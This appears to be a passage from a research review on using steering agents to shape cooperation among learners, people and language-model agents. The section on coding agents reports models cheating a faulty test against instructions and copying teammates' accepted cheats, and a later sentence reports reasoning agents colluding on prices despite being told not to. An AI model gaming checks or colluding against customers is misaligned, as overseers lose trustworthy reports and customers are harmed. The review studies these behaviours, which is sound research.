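*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for larger groups, which replaces A₂ with the sum of all co-players' advantages. This version multiplies every co-player's advantage by the same S, the agent's own recent success, so if one defector has made things go badly, the extra term favours actions that hurt the cooperators as well. Tracking each co-player's reputation would let the agent tell the defector from the cooperators.

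Song and colleagues compared the two approaches in a donation game with ten agents, all using the same method in each run. Agents that learned to rate one another and share their ratings did clearly better than LOLA agents and agents using another prominent shaping method. The comparison shows how shaping agents do among themselves in a larger group, but not how many are needed to steer a population of naive learners.

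## Evolutionary models and experiments with people

The learners in the simulations so far adjusted their behaviour to their own rewards. Players in evolutionary models instead copy others, usually favouring those who earn more, and people may do some of both. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, distinguish two ways an added agent can influence players who copy. It changes what the players around it earn, and they may also copy it. A Q-learner responds only to the change in its earnings.

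### Players that copy only one another

In the public goods simulations by Adami's group at Michigan State University, players never copy the agents. Hintze and Adami gave each of 1,024 players a probability of contributing a coin. In every generation, each player played five games at the centre of a group of five, with AI agents replacing a set fraction of the player's four neighbours. Players who earned more tended to leave more offspring. About one in a hundred offspring got a random new probability, and the rest inherited their parent's. Hintze and Adami ran each condition 100 times, with each run lasting 10,000 generations.

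Without agents, contributing became the dominant strategy only when the multiplication factor f reached about 5, the size of the group. Adding agents that always contributed did not change this threshold, however many were added. Average cooperation rose only in proportion to their number, so the rise came entirely from the agents' own contributions.

Under a second policy, another evolving probability let each player set how often the agents in its own group contributed. Because the agents' contributions cost the player nothing, players evolved agents that always contributed, but the players still kept their own coins.

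The threshold fell only when the agents mimicked the player at the centre of the group. It dropped to 2.5 when agents replaced a quarter of the neighbours and to 1.67 when they replaced half, in line with the copier calculation. The simulated agents never misread the player, so mimicry was easier for them than it would be in practice.

Fu and colleagues placed players and agents at random on a network where everyone has k neighbours. Players copy their neighbours, with a slight preference for those who earn more, but in the main model they don't copy the agents. The agents return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. In the donation game, players cooperate more than half the time in the long run if the share of agents exceeds

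((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1).

With b = 5 and c = 1, no steering agents are needed when each individual has four neighbours (k = 4), because cooperators on such a sparse network already benefit enough from neighbouring one another. The threshold is about 9% with eight neighbours and approaches c/b, or 20%, as the number of neighbours grows. In a densely connected population, these imitators therefore have the same threshold as selfish learners under stern judging.

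Even neutral agents, which neither give nor take anything, can help by keeping cooperators and defectors apart. But with eight neighbours, the threshold for neutral agents is 43%.

Adding agents beyond a certain point reduces cooperation. In simulations on networks of 800 positions, each with four neighbours, cooperation among the ordinary players peaked when agents filled 40% to 50% of the positions. Beyond that, the agents kept cooperators from forming clusters and left the players with few others to copy. In Fu and colleagues' formula, cooperation then falls back towards 50%, the level that random copying would produce. A lack of others to copy wouldn't affect learners guided by their own rewards.

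### Players that also copy the agents

Unconditional cooperators can do much better when others may copy them. Masuda's 2012 paper, *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, analyses a large population in which a player attracts copiers in proportion to

1 − w + w × (average payoff).

The strength of selection, w, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much payoffs matter. In Masuda's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 1, exploiting a cooperator earns T, and a player facing a defector earns nothing whatever it does. With y zealots for each ordinary player, all the ordinary players end up cooperating if

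T ≤ 1 + y/w.

To see why, suppose that nearly everybody cooperates. A defector earns T instead of 1, so players copy it at a rate that is higher by a fraction w(T − 1). The zealots increase the number of cooperators available to copy by a fraction y, and they never switch to defection. Cooperation wins if y is larger than w(T − 1). With T = 1.5 and w = 0.1, five zealots per hundred ordinary players are enough, but with w = 1, it takes fifty.

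The same reasoning applies to the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. At w = 0.1, a defector among cooperators attracts copiers at a rate of 1.4, compared with 1.3 for a cooperator. About eight zealots per hundred ordinary players, or 7% of the whole population, can overcome this difference, which is far below the 20% share of reciprocators that selfish learners need.

How strongly people respond to payoffs is therefore crucial. Masuda cites an experiment in which people failed to copy the more successful player about 30% of the time, which suggests a fairly weak but not extremely weak response. Results hardly changed when the zealots committed to cooperation only 90% of the time and otherwise copied other players as everyone else did.

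Cardillo and Masuda studied other copying rules in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*. Under their main rule, a player compares its payoff with another's, and the odds of copying depend exponentially on the difference. Zealots produced no critical mass under this rule in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma. By the reasoning above, if defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating, full cooperation requires 0.65 zealots per ordinary player when the response to payoffs is weak (β = 1 in their notation), and 147 at the stronger response they used in most simulations (β = 10).

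The paper gives conflicting figures for the critical mass of zealots when players copy in proportion to payoffs. The text reports 0.3 zealots per ordinary player in every game, while a table lists 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.06 for the stag hunt and none for the snowdrift game. Masuda's condition puts the threshold in that prisoner's dilemma between 0.05 and about 0.25 for the plotted strengths of selection, so a ratio of 0.3 is enough there but isn't the minimum.

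Network structure can also make zealots effective. On scale-free networks of 1,000 players, ordinary players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated much more once zealots exceeded a quarter of the population. Cooperation did not jump in this way on networks where players had similar numbers of neighbours. Players added up their payoffs over all their neighbours, so a cooperator with many neighbours could earn more than a defector with few. The result for scale-free networks changed when Cardillo and Masuda used average payoffs instead, which suggests that it depends on the advantage of having many neighbours.

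### The same bots under different updating rules

The effect of zealots can even reverse. In *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, Si, He and colleagues (2024) added bots, or automated players, to populations playing a prisoner's dilemma. The bots never changed their strategy and made up as much as half the population. The study compared a well-mixed population of 500 with a lattice of 100,000 players, each with eight neighbours, and measured cooperation only among ordinary players.

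They also tested three definitions of a strategy. In the first, players always cooperated or always defected, and 90% of the bots were cooperators. In the second, a strategy was a degree of cooperation, such as 0.9, and players earned the corresponding average payoff. In the third, a player with a strategy of 0.9 cooperated with probability 0.9 and defected otherwise, and its payoff depended on the action it took.

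| Population and type of strategy | Weak response to payoffs | Strong response to payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed, all three types | Bots help | Defection persists |
| Lattice, fixed action or degree of cooperation | Bots help | Bots undermine cooperation |
| Lattice, random action with a fixed probability | Bots help | Bots help |

Without bots, cooperators on the lattice could survive in clusters as long as defecting against a cooperator earned less than 13% more than cooperating. The bots undermined these clusters because defectors next to bots earned high payoffs and other players copied them. In harder dilemmas, where clusters couldn't survive even without bots, the bots raised cooperation slightly, but it stayed below 10% even when half the population were bots.

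In the third version, the bots helped because players copied their strategy rather than their actions. A bot that happened to defect could earn more than its neighbours, and a neighbour that copied it would then cooperate 90% of the time. This only works if players can see the probability behind an action. People usually see only the action, so in the same situation they might copy the defection.

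### Bots that change who plays with whom

Experiments with people don't need to assume an updating rule. For *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) recruited 1,024 people online and put them in groups of 16 for 30 rounds. In each round, participants could either pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents or pay nothing, and they had to make the same choice for all their neighbours. The software also gave a few participants per round the chance to form or cut a tie.

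In the first experiment, groups with bots had 16 bots, each connected to one participant. Participants began with an average of 4.4 human neighbours and one bot. Each condition had eight groups.

Cooperation declined without bots, and adding bots that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat made little difference. The payoffs help explain why the tit-for-tat bots failed. Cooperating cost a participant about 27 cents per round, while the bot's response was worth only 10 cents. Because the benefit was twice the cost, about half of a participant's neighbours would have had to reciprocate for cooperation to be profitable. The result is therefore weak evidence that people ignore reciprocators.

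Other bots always cooperated and also offered their neighbour an extra chance to change a tie with another person, which the neighbour could decline.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a randomly chosen tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting a tie to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

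All three kinds of bot offered the same number of extra changes, so the differences between them come from which ties they targeted. Offering new ties to cooperators backfired because it also helped defectors find people to exploit. Cutting ties took benefits away from defectors, and this was the only condition in which cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors. The bots cooperated with everybody, but their advice about ties depended on how people behaved. The advice still worked when participants knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them.

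A second experiment placed one bot, with five ties, in each of eight groups. If a neighbour defected, the bot replaced that neighbour with a cooperator. If a neighbour cooperated, the bot suggested that the neighbour cut a tie to a defector or, if the neighbour had no such ties, form a tie to another cooperator. Cooperation was substantially higher than in groups without bots. In later rounds the bot mostly suggested new ties to cooperators, which had backfired when bots did it from the start. By then, the bot had moved to the edge of the network, and participants were maintaining cooperation largely by themselves.

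### A trained planner and a softer approach to defectors

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), a neural network learned which ties to recommend. This planner didn't play the game itself. It received the whole network of players and everyone's last choice as input, and participants could reject its recommendations. The researchers trained it on simulated people before testing it with real ones. The 768 participants played in 48 groups of 16 for 15 rounds, with the same costs and benefits as in Shirado and Christakis's game.

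Cooperation averaged 69.5% at the start and ended at 77.7% with the trained planner, compared with 42.8% when the network never changed, 57.0% with random recommendations and 61.2% with a rule that separated cooperators from defectors. McKee and colleagues based that last rule on the earlier bot experiments, but here it only slowed the decline. This isn't an exact replication, because the two studies differ in the number of rounds and in who gives the advice. Still, the result suggests that the rise from 60.4% to 79.4% may not carry over easily to other settings.

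The trained planner almost always recommended ties between cooperators and broke ties between defectors. Early in the game, it also offered defectors new ties to cooperators, but it became more protective of cooperators as the game went on. Most defectors ended up at the edge of the network, in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators.

Defectors' average earnings never fell below those of cooperators under this strategy, so a learner that compared the two averages would have had no reason to switch to cooperating. The strategy may have worked instead because people respond to how their neighbours behave. Shirado and Christakis found that participants were more likely to cooperate when they had fewer neighbours and when more of those neighbours cooperated, and a small neighbourhood of cooperators meets both conditions.

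In a more recent experiment, the planner controlled resources instead of ties. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which people receive resources and either return them with interest or keep them. The planner learned to be more generous when resources were plentiful and to temporarily give defectors less. It produced a larger surplus than the baseline rules, including one that based giving only on cooperation. A simpler rule based on its behaviour performed about as well and was more popular with players.

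### Who gains when only some people adopt

The owners in Hintze and Adami's model exploited their agents' generosity, but people who delegate decisions to an agent do not always do so. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), participants delegated their contributions to an agent. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. The agent played in its owner's place in this experiment, whereas in the simulated public goods game the owner could keep its own coin while the agents contributed theirs.

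*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) models what happens when only some households delegate. Two households want to run an appliance at the same time, which drives up the price of electricity. In one example, each pays $500 if both keep their preferred time. If one moves to another time, its cost is $550, counting the inconvenience as $300, while the other pays $250. The total falls from $1,000 to $800, but neither household wants to be the one to move.

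If the households meet repeatedly, they can take turns. In Perera and colleagues' model, each household loses 1 if both insist, and a household that moves while the other stays loses 1 + p. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. Taking turns can be stable only if p is smaller than δ, and even then simulated households often don't end up taking turns.

An adopter's device adds a bonus to the reward it learns from when its own costs and everyone else's are both low and it has given something up to help. The device needs data only on total demand and prices, and the bonus exists only inside the device, so nobody has to pay it. When both sides adopted in a game with p = 0.5, they learned to take turns and cut their costs by about 25%, even at continuation probabilities where they would otherwise have failed.

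Perera and colleagues then gave the bonus to only one of two populations whose members play each other. Both paid less than when neither had it, but the non-adopters gained more when the continuation probability was low. The reason is that adopters are more likely to move first, and the game may end before the other side takes its turn. Their cost formulas show how unequal the result can be if the adopter always moves first:

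| Continuation probability | Both always insist | Adopter | Non-adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

At the lower probability, the adopter saves less than 1% and the non-adopter saves almost half. Perera and colleagues conclude that adopters aren't at a structural disadvantage. By the same formulas, however, an adopter that moves first pays more than 1 if δ is below p, so a bonus strong enough to produce turn-taking in that case would leave the adopter worse off. The model also has only two sides, one of which adopts completely or not at all, so it gives no critical share for a neighbourhood with many households.

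### Agreement and conflict with the learning simulations

These studies agree with the reinforcement-learning simulations when payoffs strongly affect behaviour and players don't copy the agents. Under these conditions, unconditional cooperators fail to induce cooperation in well-mixed populations in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, while agents that respond to the players' behaviour can succeed. The tie-cutting bots fit this pattern because their advice caused defectors to lose neighbours.

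Results conflict most clearly on whether unconditional cooperators can get others to cooperate. They can do so as only a few percent of the population when the other players copy one another and care little about payoffs, but no share of them is enough to make selfish Q-learners cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A designer therefore has to know how the other agents learn before choosing how the steering agents should behave.

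Results also conflict on whether a population can have too many steering agents. Under stern judging, adding more reciprocators only strengthens a selfish learner's incentive to cooperate. In Fu and colleagues' model, however, agents that respond in kind become harmful when they crowd out the players' examples. Zhao and colleagues' demanding agents also worked best at an intermediate share, though for a different reason.

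People don't fit either model completely. Participants in McKee and colleagues' experiment kept cooperating although defectors earned at least as much, which a selfish learner would not do. They also didn't simply copy the highest earners. The experiments provide little evidence about critical shares for people, because none varied the number of bots while keeping the bots' behaviour the same.

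## Populations of language-model agents

Several recent experiments have added either steering agents or agents meant to spread bad behaviour to groups of language-model agents. In most of these groups, the models' parameters stay fixed. Unlike Q-learners, the agents adapt only to their context, the text they receive before each decision, such as a list of earlier rounds. Piche et al. and Garcia Segura et al. did retrain language models on rewards, but only in two-player games.

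An agent that reads about earlier rounds may respond to the payoffs listed there or copy what others did. The larger experiments therefore test conformity more than learning from reward, and most use tasks in which no agent gains by defecting.

### Committed minorities and conventions

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played the naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a word without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its own last few encounters, and the prompt didn't mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a single word with all four models tested.

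The researchers then took groups that had settled on one of two words and introduced committed agents, which always used the other. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2% (1 of 48 agents) to 67% (16 of 24), depending on the model and the word already in use. With Llama 3.1 70B, groups abandoned one of the words without any committed agents.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended these measurements to populations of 100 to 10,000 agents. With two words and a memory of three encounters, an agent can have only 85 different histories. For each history, they recorded how likely the model was to choose each word, then simulated agents that drew their choices from these probabilities instead of calling the model for every decision. They did this for four open models.

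In small populations, the critical share varied between runs because a few chance encounters could decide the outcome. As the population grew, the share rose for some pairs of words and fell for others before settling at a fixed value. Beyond that point, doubling the population doubles the number of committed agents needed, as in the calculation for reciprocators. The next table gives examples for large populations that used names of emotions as words.

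| Words | Share needed to replace the first with the second | Share needed for the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness, joy | 3% | Over 63% |
| Joy, anger | 21% | 29% |
| Trust, anticipation | None | No share is enough |

The rewards can't explain these differences, since any matching pair of words earns the same 100 points. An agent that knew how common each word was and cared only about points would switch once more than half the population used the new one. A short memory lowers this threshold. Suppose each agent uses whichever word most of its last three partners used. If a share p of the population is committed to the new word, and x is the fraction of all choices that go to it, then in the long run

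x = p + (1 − p)(3x² − 2x³).

The last bracket is the probability that at least two of three partners used the new word. The old word survives only if the equation has a solution with x below one half, which requires p to be at most 1/9, or about 11%. This critical share is the same in both directions, and it rises to about 17% for a memory of five. Critical shares as far apart as 3% and 63% must come largely from how the model responds to the particular words.

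A designer therefore can't rely on one critical share for all language-model agents. Flint and colleagues also found that a group too small to overturn a convention directly can sometimes overturn it indirectly.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to critics who object that emergent behaviour of this kind can't be told apart from data leakage, in which models reproduce material from their training data. The models' training data probably included descriptions of naming games, but published results with people wouldn't obviously lead to such different thresholds for the same two words.

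### How strongly agents follow the majority

A minority can move a population from one consensus to another only if the population can reach a consensus in the first place. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether agents can agree, using ten models and groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. One agent at a time then saw everyone else's opinion and chose again, without any memory, reward or instruction to agree.

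The probability of choosing the first opinion followed the formula

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is the fraction of agents holding the first opinion minus the fraction holding the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

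Suppose 70% of a large group holds the first opinion, so m is 0.4. An agent then chooses that opinion with probability 60% if β is 0.5, 69% if β is 1 and 83% if β is 2. The majority shrinks in the first two cases and grows in the third. In general, a majority can sustain itself only if β is above 1. A group of N agents can fully agree only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

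For most models, β falls as the group grows, so consensus becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested. More capable models generally had higher limits, so today's models can probably agree in larger groups. But agreeing on an arbitrary option is much easier than cooperating. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

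The study had no committed agents, but its formula can be used to estimate their effect. In a large group whose model has no preference between two opinions, agents committed to one opinion can overturn a consensus on the other if they make up about 16% of the whole group when β is 2, 24% when β is 3 and 29% when β is 4. Stronger conformity therefore also makes it harder for a minority to change an existing consensus.

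De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested committed agents directly in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, and added a term for the model's own preference to the formula. When conformity was strong and the preference weak, a group could remain stuck on the opinion its model disfavoured. The fitted formula predicts that this can happen for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

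In one experiment, 35 committed agents joined 50 ordinary ones, making up 41% of the enlarged group. The ordinary agents switched to the opinion they had initially disfavoured and kept it after the committed agents left. But on a question about renewable energy, even when 225 committed agents joined (82% of the enlarged group), the ordinary agents changed their opinion only while the committed agents were present.

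The study calls a consensus misaligned when it goes against the opinion the group would reach from an even split. Such a consensus isn't necessarily harmful, and a committed minority could also move a group towards a better opinion. As with steering agents in the stag hunt, a temporary minority can have a lasting effect, whether its owner's aims are good or bad.

### Cheating and warnings among coding agents

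The clearest evidence of harmful influence comes from programming tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by finding a forbidden way to pass.

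Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The team figures appear to come from records that the members produced themselves. Some problems may have led to more cheating than others, making agents working on them more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat.

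An experiment with planted records avoids this difficulty. With the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The baseline was much higher here, perhaps because agents read a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That statement alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

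Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the record, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one. An agent that only repeated what had earned approval would have had no reason to do this. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows them how to pass the test.

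The closest evidence on steering towards good conduct comes from Vaid's experiment with 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent had six neighbours and saw the code those neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without a label showing whether it had been accepted. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 honest agents (a quarter of the total). The other 191 agents could choose whether to cheat.

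In some networks the honest agents only submitted correct code, while in others they also posted warnings that the test was faulty. The results cover only the ordinary agents, so the honest agents' own behavior does not directly affect them.

| Honest agents | Ordinary agents cheating after three rounds | Approximate number per network |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 30% | 57 of 191 |
| Posted warnings | 12% | 23 of 191 |

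Cheating spread mainly between neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The evidence for warnings is narrow, despite the number of agents. Judging by the reported counts, each percentage in the table comes from four networks, all working on the same problem. In the other four networks, which worked on a different problem, no ordinary agent cheated. Vaid also kept the share of honest agents at 25% and included no network without them, so the experiment can't identify a critical share or show whether silent honest agents had any effect.

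Honest agents that say nothing may even make others more likely to cheat when honest work fails, because the others see only that correct code doesn't pass. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

Vaid varied the number of warnings in smaller teams. When the record showed six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. These warnings came before any approval of the cheat. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. Warnings worked well as messages in the team chat but had almost no effect as notes in the record.

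Honest agents were most effective when they explained the problem before anyone approved the cheat. Unlike reciprocators or payments, their warnings didn't change what other agents earned. The honest agents in this experiment could also cite a clear rule, which agents in a social dilemma may lack.

### Always-contributing agents in a public goods game

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of cooperative agents in a social dilemma, a ten-round public goods game played in groups of ten. Each agent started with 10 tokens and chose what fraction of its current wealth to contribute each round. The multiplication factor was 3, so an agent got back only 0.3 tokens for every token it contributed.

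Each group had zero, one or two fixed contributors, agents that always contributed everything. The results cover only the other, ordinary agents. Without fixed contributors, ordinary agents initially contributed about 55% of their wealth. The table shows how their contributions then changed when the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, the baseline model in the statistical analysis.

| Share of fixed contributors | Change in ordinary agents' contribution rate per round |
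|---|---|
| 0% | −3.1 percentage points |
| 10% | −0.2 percentage points |
| 20% | +1.2 percentage points |

One fixed contributor almost stopped the decline, and two reversed it. Showing every agent's contributions, instead of just the group average, helped about as much as one fixed contributor. Models differed in how strongly they responded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most likely to increase its contributions over time.

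This is induced cooperation, but selfish Q-learners would not have responded this way, because they would still have lost 0.7 on each token they contributed. The language models behaved more like the imitators in the evolutionary studies.

Hu and colleagues also asked each agent to predict the others' contributions. When the group included fixed contributors, ordinary agents gave less relative to their predictions, which the researchers interpret as free-riding. Part of this drop could occur even if ordinary agents didn't change their behaviour. If they contribute 50%, two fixed contributors giving 100% raise the average among an agent's nine partners to 61%. An agent that expects this increase but still contributes 50% will give less relative to its prediction.

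The cooperation generally did not carry over to a new group. In an eleventh round, each agent played once with nine strangers and kept only a summary of its earlier beliefs. Having played with fixed contributors before made no significant difference overall. GPT-4.1 was an exception, contributing more if it had played with two fixed contributors and everyone's contributions had been visible. This test doesn't show whether the original group would have kept cooperating after the fixed contributors left.

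The study can't identify a critical share either. It tested no share above 20%, so the gradual response at 10% and 20% doesn't rule out a jump at a higher share. Each combination of conditions also had only three runs, with the models set to give nearly deterministic answers.

Newer models may be harder to steer by example. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned before acting. The researchers compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile:

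- playing the game repeatedly
- giving agents reputations
- letting a third party play on the agents' behalf
- contracts that set payments between players according to the outcome

Contracts and third-party mediation worked best among capable models. Cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when agents faced changing partners, as they would in a large population. These results give some support to steering with payments, although the agents agree to contracts among themselves and no outside party pays them.

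Cooperation among pricing agents can also be collusion against customers. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude even when told not to.

None of these experiments tested steering in a deployed system. Flint and colleagues mention agents forming communities on Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents, but each population they tested used a single model and random pairings. They leave open how the thresholds would change in natural settings, where different models interact and the connections between agents change over time. Vaid likewise leaves open how often a first cheat arises in deployed teams.
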